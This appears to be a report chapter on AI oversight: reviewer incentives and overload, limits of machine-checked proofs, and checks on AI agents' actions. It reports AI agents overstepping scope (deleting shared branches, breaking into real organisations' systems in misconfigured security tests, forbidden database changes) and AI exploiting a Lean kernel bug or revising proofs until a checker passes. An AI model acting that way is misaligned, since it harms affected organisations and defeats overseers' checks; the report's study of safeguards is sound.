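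Suppose careful review takes effort that the clerk values at €1 per entry and catches 80% of errors, and she receives a bonus for every entry that turns out to be correct. Her effort changes whether she gets the bonus only when the AI system has made an error and she catches it. For careful review to be worth her effort, the bonus must therefore be at least €1 / (0.8 × *p*), where *p* is the AI system's error rate.

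| AI error rate | Bonus needed per correct entry |
|---|---|
| 10% | €12.50 |
| 1% | €125 |
| 0.1% | €1,250 |

The company would pay this bonus on almost every entry. Yin and colleagues prove that if reviewers are risk-neutral and their pay rises linearly with accuracy, the expected cost grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*. More elaborate schemes can slow this growth, but no scheme based only on accuracy can stop it.

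Their remedy is to pay reviewers for catching planted errors. If the supervisor plants errors in 5% of entries and pays €25 for each one the clerk catches, careful work earns her an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × €25 = €1 per entry. That covers her effort however accurate the AI system becomes, provided she cannot tell which errors are planted.

Whether her attention is worth paying for still depends on the break-even rule, so the paradox matters most for rare and very expensive mistakes.

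These results come from a model in which reviewers respond only to money and nobody can observe their effort. Many reviewers also care about doing the job well. Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* says that professional norms alone are not enough to sustain attention, but a theoretical model cannot establish that. Some experimental evidence supports using incentives. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), people without a suitable reward for checking tended to accept AI recommendations even when their own judgement would have been better. Results improved when bonuses targeted the cases where human judgement was likely to add the most, though participants found the work more demanding and completed fewer tasks.

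### More outputs, fewer errors in each

A lower error rate does not reduce the number of errors if volume grows faster than the rate falls. In Naito's example, AI triples the number of applications to an agency while better screening halves its error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half (3 × 0.5 = 1.5).

The table gives one set of figures that would produce this result, assuming reviewers catch 80% of harmful applications. The last column shows what happens if the agency can still review only 1,000 applications and approves the rest unread.

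| | Before | Three times the volume, all reviewed | Three times the volume, 1,000 reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Harmful applications | 100 | 150 | 150 |
| Caught in review | 80 | 120 | 40 |
| Harmful approvals | 20 | 30 | 110 |

The agency also approves many more good products, and each approved product is safer than before as long as the agency reviews everything. This is a fair objection where benefits can offset harms. Naito replies that in fields such as patents, litigation and peer review, people's tolerance depends on the absolute number of serious failures. The objection fails in the last column because the share of applications that end in a harmful approval rises from 2% to 3.7%.

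Agencies spend less time on each application, though they rarely approve any unread. Naito cites research on patent examiners, which found that when a promotion reduced the hours they had for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. The pressure on reviewers' time is growing in some places. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the November total, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

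Hiring more reviewers helps only temporarily if the load keeps growing. At 30% growth a year, an agency that doubles its capacity will have twice the load to review in about 2.6 years.

### Evidence from software companies

Programmers normally submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague can comment on, approve or refuse. This leaves good records of who reviewed what. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied one medium-sized company whose chief technology officer asked in June 2025 for merged pull requests per engineer to double within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

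By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. AI caused only part of this 2.09-fold increase, and the researchers' preferred estimate of its effect is a factor of 1.46. The company's total pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

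| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month and gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment. If the shares in the table apply to the same months as the growth in volume, the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, while the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

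Despite this, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change (reverts) declined slightly. The share that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. These findings are reasonable evidence that quality did not collapse.

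The revert rate is weak evidence that the missing reviews were unnecessary. A revert happens only when someone notices a fault and decides to undo the whole change, so the rate misses faults that nobody has found or that a programmer repairs with a new change. The share of changes reverted can also fall while the number of reverts rises. At the usage levels of April 2026, reverts per developer had grown 1.4 times, but all pull requests had grown 1.8 times. The merge rate is also a weak measure of quality because it depends on how strict the reviewers are. None of these figures would show whether code had become harder to maintain or whether any employee still understood it.

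The company gave its developers unlimited AI tools and had many new projects, so other companies may see smaller gains. Results from open-source projects are less uniform. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers projects from 224 organisations. It found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and that the rate for AI pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without explicit review.

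In an earlier trial, which METR ran in 2025, AI instead slowed developers down. The 16 experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks for which they could use AI, though they believed it had made them faster. That result applies to early-2025 tools and large projects the developers already knew well. In a follow-up reported in February 2026, METR estimated that developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. METR considered the new data unreliable because many developers had withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI.

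### Aiming reviewers at doubtful cases

People do not have to review every output. If an automated check first flags the doubtful ones, reviewers have less to read and see errors more often. In the earlier base-rate example, 46% of the flagged outputs were wrong, and people miss far fewer targets at that rate than at 1%.

Agarwal and colleagues found in a fact-checking experiment that the best policy was to accept the AI system's verdict when it was confident and send uncertain statements to people. The experiment used GPT-4o. They estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, people would still receive a substantial, though much smaller, share of the statements but would improve overall accuracy only negligibly. This estimate assumes that people would respond to the newer model's probabilities as they did to the older one's.

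The saving depends on how well the AI system's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. The second system therefore needed about a quarter less review, which a buyer who compared only accuracy would have missed.

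Confidence sometimes hardly helps in choosing between human and AI answers. *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested 1,886 questions on which the AI system was about as confident when wrong as when right. Choosing by confidence raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. There was also little to gain, because the AI system was wrong and the human right on only 8.9% of the questions.

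Directing reviewers to doubtful cases is therefore a good way to reduce their overload when those cases are the ones that are wrong. Some random review is still needed to catch confident mistakes.

### Conditions for effective review

A reviewer needs evidence that did not come from the AI system. If the clerk sees only the system's entry and explanation, she can judge whether they are consistent, but she cannot tell that the customer ordered 40 brakes, not 400. The maze experiments suggest she is more likely to check if checking is easy, for example when the original order appears beside the entry.

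Reviewers are less influenced by an AI system's answer if they form their own view first. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that made people think before relying on AI, including one that asked for their own decision first. As a group, these designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people liked them less. Deciding first can also reduce accuracy. *Who Goes First?* (2022), by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, found that veterinary radiologists who recorded a provisional answer first agreed less with the AI system, whether it was right or wrong. The method is therefore better suited to catching AI errors than to getting the most accurate answer.

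Specific questions help more than a general request to look for problems. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment that completely removed the rare-target effect by asking which item most resembled the target instead of whether a target was present. The effect returned when other researchers also asked whether that item was the target. So a question such as "Which figure in this summary has the weakest support?" may direct a reviewer to an error, but she could still approve it.

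Time limits should protect reviewers from both haste and fatigue. The patent research shows the danger of allowing too little time per item. Long sessions are also a problem. In Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s, people watching a dial for rare signals missed noticeably more of them after the first half-hour. A company can limit how many items a reviewer checks per day and how long each session lasts. A compulsory pause before each approval is less promising, because delays did not fix the rare-target effect. People who approve an AI agent's actions many times a day face the same difficulty.

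The last condition is that reviewers have the authority to refuse. A review that cannot stop anything has no value for the decision, however many errors it finds. Some of the best evidence comes from a study of 103 intensive care units in Michigan, which Peter Pronovost and colleagues reported in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (2006). The units adopted a checklist for inserting catheters and a rule that staff should stop a doctor who skipped a step, except in an emergency. The median infection rate fell from 2.7 per 1,000 catheter-days to zero within three months. The study had no comparison group, and it cannot separate the effect of the rule from that of the checklist.

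Reviewers with formal authority to refuse work can have less power to do so in practice. At the company that He and colleagues studied, management measured success by merged pull requests, so every refusal lowered the number that everyone was trying to double. A planted error can also test whether a reviewer has this power, if the supervisor records whether the clerk's objection stopped the order.

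## Formal verification: what a machine-checked proof establishes

Formal verification means writing an exact requirement for a program, or an exact statement of a theorem, proving that it holds, and having a computer check every step of the proof. A proof about a program covers every possible input, whereas tests show only how the program behaved on the inputs somebody tried. But a proof establishes only the requirement or statement as written, and only if its assumptions hold.

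The work has six steps:

1. Someone states a requirement in ordinary language.
2. A person or an AI system translates it into a specification, which is a precise statement in a formal language.
3. A person or an AI system writes a program. In mathematics there is usually no program, and the specification is the theorem itself.
4. A person or an AI system writes a proof that the program meets the specification, or that the theorem is true.
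5. A small program called a proof checker accepts or rejects the proof.
6. A person reads the specification and its assumptions, and decides whether they match the original requirement.

Lean is a programming language and proof checker that many mathematicians use. A small section of its code, the kernel, checks proofs by applying basic logical rules (*Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Hindustan Times).

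### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose the brake company asks an AI system for a program that sorts orders by the number of days until delivery. The specification reads "the output list is sorted", meaning that no number is larger than the one after it. The AI system could write a program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list. An empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order, so the program meets the specification for every input. The proof takes one line, and the checker would correctly accept it.

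The company could add that the output must contain the same values as the input. That rules out the empty list but still permits a program that deletes duplicates, so if two orders were due in three days, one would disappear. The company also needs to require that each value appear the same number of times in the output as in the input.

| Program | Output for 3, 1, 3 | Sorted | Sorted, same values | Sorted, same values the same number of times |
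|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns an empty list | Nothing | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Sorts and deletes duplicates | 1, 3 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Sorts correctly | 1, 3, 3 | Pass | Pass | Pass |

If the program builds its output by inserting one number at a time, a proof of the full specification has to show that each insertion keeps the list in order and adds exactly one copy of that number. Repeating this argument for each number proves the specification for lists of any length.

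Even this specification leaves out speed, so a program that took a year to sort ten orders would satisfy it. An easy way to test a specification before relying on it, as in the table, is to write a few deliberately bad programs and see whether it excludes them.

### Why the proof can come from an untrusted AI

Like the certificates described earlier, a proof contains everything needed to check it, so its validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. A valid proof from an unreliable AI system is as good as one from a professor. *DafnyBench* (2024), a test of AI on software verification, makes the related point that nobody has to verify the AI's own process, because the AI can keep trying until its output passes.

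Repeated attempts are much riskier with a fallible judge, which accepts some wrong answers, than with a sound proof checker, which accepts no invalid proof. But repeated attempts make a weak specification more dangerous. An AI system that keeps trying until something passes may well end up with a program that always returns the empty list, because that program is the easiest to write and prove.

### The trusted base

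A proof checker's verdict holds only if several other things are correct. Together they form the trusted base.

| Part of the trusted base | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The specification | It permits programs that the user would reject |
| The axioms | Someone has added an assumption that nobody proved |
| The checker | A bug lets an invalid proof through |
| The compiler and hardware | The computer runs something different from the program in the proof |
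| The model of the surroundings | The network, operating system or user does something the proof assumes never happens |

According to the software company noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, Lean's main library rests on three standard axioms, and one command lists any others that a theorem uses. A reader also has to check that no `sorry` remains in the proof, since that word is a placeholder for an unproved step.

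Proof checkers are small, but they do have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whether a simple sequence of halving and tripling always ends at 1. It contained no valid argument, but Lean accepted it because it exploited a bug in the kernel. According to skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it three days later to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers produced a fix within an hour of his report. Since any statement follows from a contradiction, someone could have used the bug to "prove" any theorem.

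A second checker, nanoda, did not have this bug but had another, and Lean (2026) warns in its release notes that a single malicious proof could have exploited both. The bug also worked against Lean's *Comparator*, a tool for judging proofs from untrusted sources. In September the developers fixed three more bugs of this kind, which testers had found by using AI to attack the kernel.

Two independent checkers protect very well against honest mistakes, because a mistake is unlikely to trigger a different bug in each. They protect less well against an AI system that searches for anything both checkers will accept. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* offers a wager that, within a year, someone will publish a flawed AI-written proof of a significant result, that the proof will pass Comparator, and that experts will take at least 48 hours to find the flaw.

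### Bugs in verified systems

Some of the best evidence on how verified software fails comes from distributed systems, in which several computers work together over a network. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) reviewed and tested the code of three such systems with machine-checked proofs (IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar) and found 16 bugs. Some crashed servers, and others made them return incorrect results.

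The bugs were where verified parts met unverified ones. They were in the specifications, the tools used with the proofs, and the shim layer, which is the unproved code that connects a verified program to the operating system and network. Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate.

The MIT course notes *Study of correctness of verified systems* add that a specification may promise too little or too much. Suppose the specification for a payment server omits the requirement that each request take effect at most once. If the network repeats a message and the server charges a customer twice, the server still meets its specification.

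In an email discussion of the study, Faria (2017) emphasised the absence of protocol bugs, and Jones (2017) quoted the finding that unverified distributed systems do have them. But Jones objected that verified systems should be compared with systems whose developers spent the same effort on other methods, such as testing. This is a good objection, because a proof that takes years has to be better than years of testing. The study supports a narrower conclusion, that the proofs established what they were meant to and the remaining bugs were in parts they didn't cover.

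A dispute in February 2026 followed the same pattern. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026) reported five vulnerabilities in CE Labs' cryptographic libraries. CE Labs replied that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Both claims can be true if the vulnerabilities were in unverified parts of the libraries, but a customer who installs a library runs all of it. Testers of verified software should therefore focus on its specification and its connections to other software.

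### Mistranslated statements and proofs

A Lean version of a mathematical proof can pass the checker even if it differs from what the mathematician wrote. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this with a small example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², though the correct factors are (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). They asked for a Lean version that would pass, and ChatGPT supplied a correct proof that used the right factors. Anyone who took Lean's approval to mean that the original proof was correct would have been misled.

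A definition can also be wrong. In May 2025, González announced in *MENTA v6* that Lean had verified a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem. Another member of the Lean forum soon pointed out that a comment in the code described its zeta function, which the hypothesis is about, as a stub, or stand-in for the real one. A proof about a stand-in may establish nothing about the real function, even if Lean has checked it.

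The most prominent AI case concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a $1 million Millennium Prize for determining whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that it can, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. About 10,000 AI agents working together produced the proof in 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check a version in Lean.

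Bastounis and colleagues found differences between that version and OpenAI's paper. A lemma in the paper limits the size of a function's first *m* derivatives by using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs *m* + 5, so the AI had proved a weaker statement than the one it was supposed to translate. A second estimate differs in both its formula and the argument behind it.

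These differences do not affect the main theorem, because the Lean code proves it in a different way. A reader can rely on the Lean check to know that the theorem is true, but not to reuse the lemma with four extra derivatives. The Hindustan Times article *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen, one of the three researchers, thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

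Such mismatches are likely whenever an AI system revises a translation until Lean accepts it, since Lean does not compare the result with the paper. Bastounis and colleagues argue that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical writing is harder than the halting problem, the task of determining whether an arbitrary program will stop, which Turing proved impossible. This limits what an automatic translator can guarantee for all texts. People can still compare one paper with its Lean version, though Bastounis and colleagues found that very slow. When they asked ChatGPT to look for discrepancies, it described each of the two in just over three minutes.

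### The status of the Navier–Stokes claim

By the end of November 2026, OpenAI's main theorem had passed a machine check, but the written argument in its paper had not. In September, mathematicians said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that they believed the proof was technically correct but had learned very little from its 166 pages.

The theorem also covers only part of what a physicist might want to know. OpenAI proved that a flow can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, a version that the Clay Institute's official description allows. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a paper claiming the same result without any force. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, they had not yet released a numerical certificate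 that their proof depends on, so others could not fully check it.

OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. The company could not have received it yet, because the institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

### How mathematicians checked the Riemann hypothesis

Also on 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked with Claude and admitted that he did not yet fully understand the result. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to read.

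The next day the Lean community and the community behind Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, certified that the statement and the proof were correct. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), they used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly the statement already in Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll had published a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis the year before in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), as part of their work on Mathlib. Using an existing statement is much better than letting the AI system that writes a proof also write the statement, since it could make the statement easier to prove.

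Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities ran several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. They also checked an inert copy of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. These precautions address most of the weaknesses that the Collatz "disproof" exposed four months earlier.

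On 22 November the Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, said he was 98% or 99% confident in the proof.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they cover 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. A typical result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro compute.

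At the end of November, about 42% of the manuscripts' main results had Lean proofs, according to repository figures cited in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The rest need human checking, and some have already failed it. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one contained a sign error in an argument that the other two relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

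A manuscript without a Lean proof should count as an unreviewed claim. A Lean proof makes the formal theorem far more certain, but the proof isn't evidence of how the AI found the result. OpenAI says nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating that claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the work.

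OpenAI has published even less about a later claim. On 26 October it announced that its model had proved part of another Millennium Prize Problem, on the Yang–Mills theory in physics. It withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists considered what to do with it, so nobody else can yet check the claim.

### Benchmarks for verified software

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI can write a program that provably meets a given formal specification, a task they call vericoding. Their benchmark contains 12,504 specifications in three languages.

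| Language | Specifications | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% |
| Verus, for programs in Rust | 2,334 | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% |

The table is a poor guide to the best language for a particular project, because the problems differ between languages and Dafny finds many proof steps automatically. Adding a description in ordinary language did not significantly improve the results. AI's success rate on the narrower task of getting Dafny to verify programs had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year.

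These scores are from September 2025 and are probably too low for the best models of late 2026. AI systems have since produced the Lean proofs for Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, as well as the verified software and processor design mentioned earlier. But those projects used far more computing or human direction than a single benchmark problem does. The benchmark also supplies the specification, so a high score is no evidence that a model would detect an incomplete specification, such as one for a sorting program that requires only that the output list be sorted.

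### When a proof is worth its cost

Proofs used to take so much work that few projects could justify them. *seL4* (2009), by Gerwin Klein and colleagues, describes the proof of the seL4 kernel (the core of an operating system). The proof took about 20 person-years for roughly 8,700 lines of code. About 11 of those person-years went on seL4 itself and the rest on reusable tools. At 1,700 working hours a year, the total is almost four hours per line. University of Washington lecture slides on Verdi describe a program of about 1,000 lines that needed some 35,000 lines of proof.

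Formalising mathematics was also slow. In Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, Floris van Doorn of the University of Bonn said in August 2025 that formalising a one-page textbook proof took several days or even weeks. Thakker (2026), in *Lean 4 Formal Proofs*, compares OpenAI's 17 hours with an older estimate of 40 hours per textbook page, and concludes that the cost fell by a factor of about 10,000. Those two figures support a factor of only about 390, because a 166-page paper would take 6,640 hours at 40 hours a page. Even that factor compares a person's working hours with an AI system's running time, and leaves out the cost of the computing.

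AI reduces the cost of writing a proof more than the cost of deciding what to prove. Suppose the brake company makes an electronic controller for anti-lock brakes, and a software fault would cause a €2 million recall. The specification covers 80% of the possible faults, so a proof would rule those out. If the proof and specification together cost €20,000, then by the break-even rule they are worthwhile when the chance of a fault is above 1.25%. If AI cuts the cost of the proof to €200 but the specification still takes €1,000 of an engineer's time, the threshold falls to 0.075%.

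A fault in the program that sorts orders might cost €500. Even if the program were certain to be wrong, a proof that ruled out 80% of faults would save at most €400, which is less than its €1,200 cost, so a few tests would be enough.

Formal proof is now worth the effort mainly for programs that many people depend on and whose requirements are short compared with their code, such as cryptographic libraries, compilers, operating-system kernels and controllers for dangerous machines. It can also be worth the effort for a small but critical part of an ordinary program, such as the rule against paying an invoice twice. It is of little use for a market summary, because nobody can formally specify what it means to include everything important.

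### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want to extend these guarantees to AI systems that act in the physical world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes that such a system should come with a quantitative safety guarantee, produced from three components:

- a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the effects that are acceptable
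- a verifier, which provides a proof or comparable assurance that the system meets the specification in that model

The guarantee may also be an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

The obvious objection is that nobody has an adequate model of the world. A proof about a model establishes little about the real world if the two behave differently. Fonseca and colleagues found that false assumptions caused bugs even in computer networks, which are much simpler than a street or a hospital.

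The proponents answer that the model need not be complete. How much detail it needs depends on the safety specification and the context of use. Where a model cannot predict something exactly, it can overestimate the possible effects, so that the guarantee covers the worst case.

Suppose a robot in the brake company's warehouse must never hit anyone while it is moving. It travels at 1 metre per second and takes one second to stop, covering half a metre as it slows. The model assumes only that nobody moves faster than 2 metres per second, and does not predict where people will go. A person can come at most 2 metres closer while the robot stops, so the gap shrinks by at most 2.5 metres. If the robot always starts braking when someone is 3 metres away, it will be stationary before anyone reaches it.

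The proof is simple, but somebody has to check its assumptions about the warehouse. Someone running at 5 metres per second would close the gap, and so could a wet floor or a dirty sensor. If nobody exceeds the speed limit in 30,000 randomly chosen observations, the rule of three supports a rate of violations below about 1 in 10,000, but only under the conditions the company observed. The company could instead assume that people may run at 5 metres per second, but the robot would then have to brake whenever anyone came within about 6 metres, which could make it useless in a busy aisle.

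The proponents' answer is therefore convincing for tasks like this one, where engineers can measure the limits and still leave the machine enough freedom to do its job. It is much weaker for an AI system that advises millions of people or runs a company. Nobody knows how to put a reliable limit on how people will respond to such a system, and a model that allowed for every possible response would rule out almost everything useful the system could do.

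## Checking actions before and after an AI agent takes them

An AI agent can take actions such as paying an invoice, deleting a file or cancelling a booking. Few of these actions have a formal specification to check them against, so people usually have to check them in other ways. Some checks help only if they happen before the action.

Suppose the brake company lets an agent pay its suppliers. When the agent is about to pay invoice 417, for €1,240, the company is relying on four claims:

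| Claim | Check | Favourable result for invoice 417 |
|---|---|---|
| The action is permitted | Compare it with the scope of the authorisation | The agent may pay approved suppliers up to €5,000 |
| Its assumptions hold | Look at the current state | The invoice is still unpaid and the supplier's account number is current |
| It will do what the company expects | Run a preview | The payment system lists one payment of €1,240 |
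| The agent has done it | Read the result from the system concerned | The bank's records show the payment |

Even an authorised payment can go wrong, for example if the supplier closed the account last week.

### The scope of an authorisation

An authorisation should state which actions it covers, on which records, up to what amount and until when, but ordinary requests rarely do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's log of incidents with its own agents. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program), and it tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only those on his own computer. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been someone else's.

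Anthropic uses a classifier, an AI model that can block a risky action before the agent takes it. The classifier treats an action as authorised if the user asked for it, but not if the agent chose it for itself. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow something harmful.

In a test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted, the classifier missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A limit that the payment system enforces is much more reliable, because the bank can refuse any payment from the agent above €5,000 without interpreting what the manager meant.

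### Looking at the current state

An agent may act on information that is out of date or that nobody has confirmed. If it reads the list of unpaid invoices at 9:00 and a colleague pays invoice 417 at 9:30, the agent could pay it again at 10:00. Having the agent check the invoice again just before it pays reduces this risk. If the payment system checks the invoice's status and makes the payment in a single operation, there is no gap between the check and the payment.

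A user's complaint can also be mistaken. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) describes a test in which agents are falsely told that their correct work is wrong, then scored on the state in which they leave it. An agent that inspects the work before changing it may discover that nothing needs fixing.

A check made just before an action can fail if it lacks the relevant facts. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran agents on 2,160 simulated customer-service requests to an airline and a shop. In 11.1% of cases, agents without extra checks changed the database when the rules required them to leave it alone. Im added checks that examined the evidence before a change, sent a rejected change back to the agent to correct, or stopped and passed the case to a person. None significantly reduced the forbidden changes. In the cases Im traced, the summary given to the checks left out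 facts such as the order's status and whether the customer had proved their identity, so the checks rejected valid requests.

### The misconfigured evaluations

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which a model had to find hidden information by breaking into a fictional company's computers. The model was told that everything was simulated and that it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner that provided the test environment. Neither company had confirmed that the model was offline.

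Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, involving six runs and three organisations. The earliest happened in April, but Anthropic did not discover any of them until late July. The two organisations it had reached had not noticed the intrusions.

The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the targets were real and continued. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but concluded that it was still in a simulation. An internal research model stopped once it had evidence that its target was real. Anthropic cautions that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison.

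Anthropic says that testing every route to the internet before the exercises began would have helped expose the problem sooner. It also thinks the models would probably not have gone online if their instructions had clearly stated which systems were in scope. Checking the assumption about internet access and the models' permissions would have been a small burden compared with the harm.

Reviewing a sample of runs afterwards would have been a poor substitute. A random sample of 3,000 runs would have had only about a 12% chance of including any of the six, and the intrusion would already have happened. The account is Anthropic's own, published while the company was still discussing an independent review with METR.

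### Previews and dry runs

A dry run does a program's calculations and lists the changes the program would make, without making them. Before the agent pays this week's invoices, the payment system might list 61 payments totalling €74,000. A manager who expects about 60 would probably notice if the list had 610, or if one payment were €124,000 instead of €1,240. The list should come from the payment system, because an agent that has misunderstood the task could repeat the mistake in its own description.

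A preview can go out of date before the agent acts, and it covers only what the system can predict. For example, it may not show that the supplier's bank will reject a transfer. If no preview is available, the agent can try the action on a small scale. It could change the price of one product on the company's website and look at the page before changing the other 400. This trial would reveal a mistake that affects every product, such as a misplaced decimal point, but could easily miss one that affects only a few.

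### Reversibility

The cost of an error depends heavily on whether someone can undo it. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 0.5% of payments, and having a clerk check a payment before it is sent costs €1.

| | Error can be undone | Error cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an error | €20 | €2,000 |
| Expected loss per unchecked payment | €0.10 | €10 |
| Cost of checking first | €1 | €1 |
| Better choice | Pay, then reconcile | Check, then pay |

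A clerk reconciles payments afterwards by comparing the bank statement with the invoices. If her time costs €50 per 1,000 payments, this adds €0.05 per payment to the expected loss of €0.10. The total of €0.15 is still far less than the €1 cost of checking a payment beforehand. When the company can't recover the money, reconciliation only reveals the loss, though it may prevent the agent from repeating the mistake next month. By the break-even rule, a perfect check before each payment is worth €1 if an error would cost more than €200.

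Errors can also become harder to undo over time. The company could deduct a duplicate payment from a regular supplier's next invoice, but money sent to a stranger's account may be gone within a day. The clerk has to reconcile often enough to find errors while she can still correct them easily.

Anthropic applies the same principle to programming. Its agents can edit files inside a project without a check by the classifier, because users can review the edits later in the project's version history. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) rates harm from 0 to 10. Overwriting a temporary file on the user's own computer scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company scores 10. Before an agent runs a command that could discard unsaved changes to a project, the classifier also receives the project's current status, which shows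 what the user could lose.

Making an action reversible can be cheaper than checking it. Suppose the agent also deletes old customer records, with the same 0.5% error rate, and a wrong deletion costs €2,000. If keeping a copy costs €0.05 per record and reduces the cost of a wrong deletion to €20, the expected cost per record falls from €10 to €0.15. This works only if somebody notices the mistake before the company deletes the copy. It also does not work for every action. If an email reveals a confidential price, sending a correction will not make the recipient forget it.

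### Errors over many steps

Small error rates accumulate when every step must be right. If an agent completes each step correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 20 steps without an error about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.818).

| Steps | All correct, at 99% per step | All correct, at 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 20 | 82% | 98% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% |
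| 100 | 37% | 90% |

Checks along the way prevent the agent from building on a mistake, but checking every step can take longer than redoing some work. Suppose a task has 20 steps that take a minute each. A check also takes a minute and finds any error made since the previous check, in which case the agent repeats all the steps since that previous check. If each step has a probability *s* of being right, the expected time to complete *n* steps and pass one check, including repeats, is (*n* + 1)/*s*ⁿ minutes.

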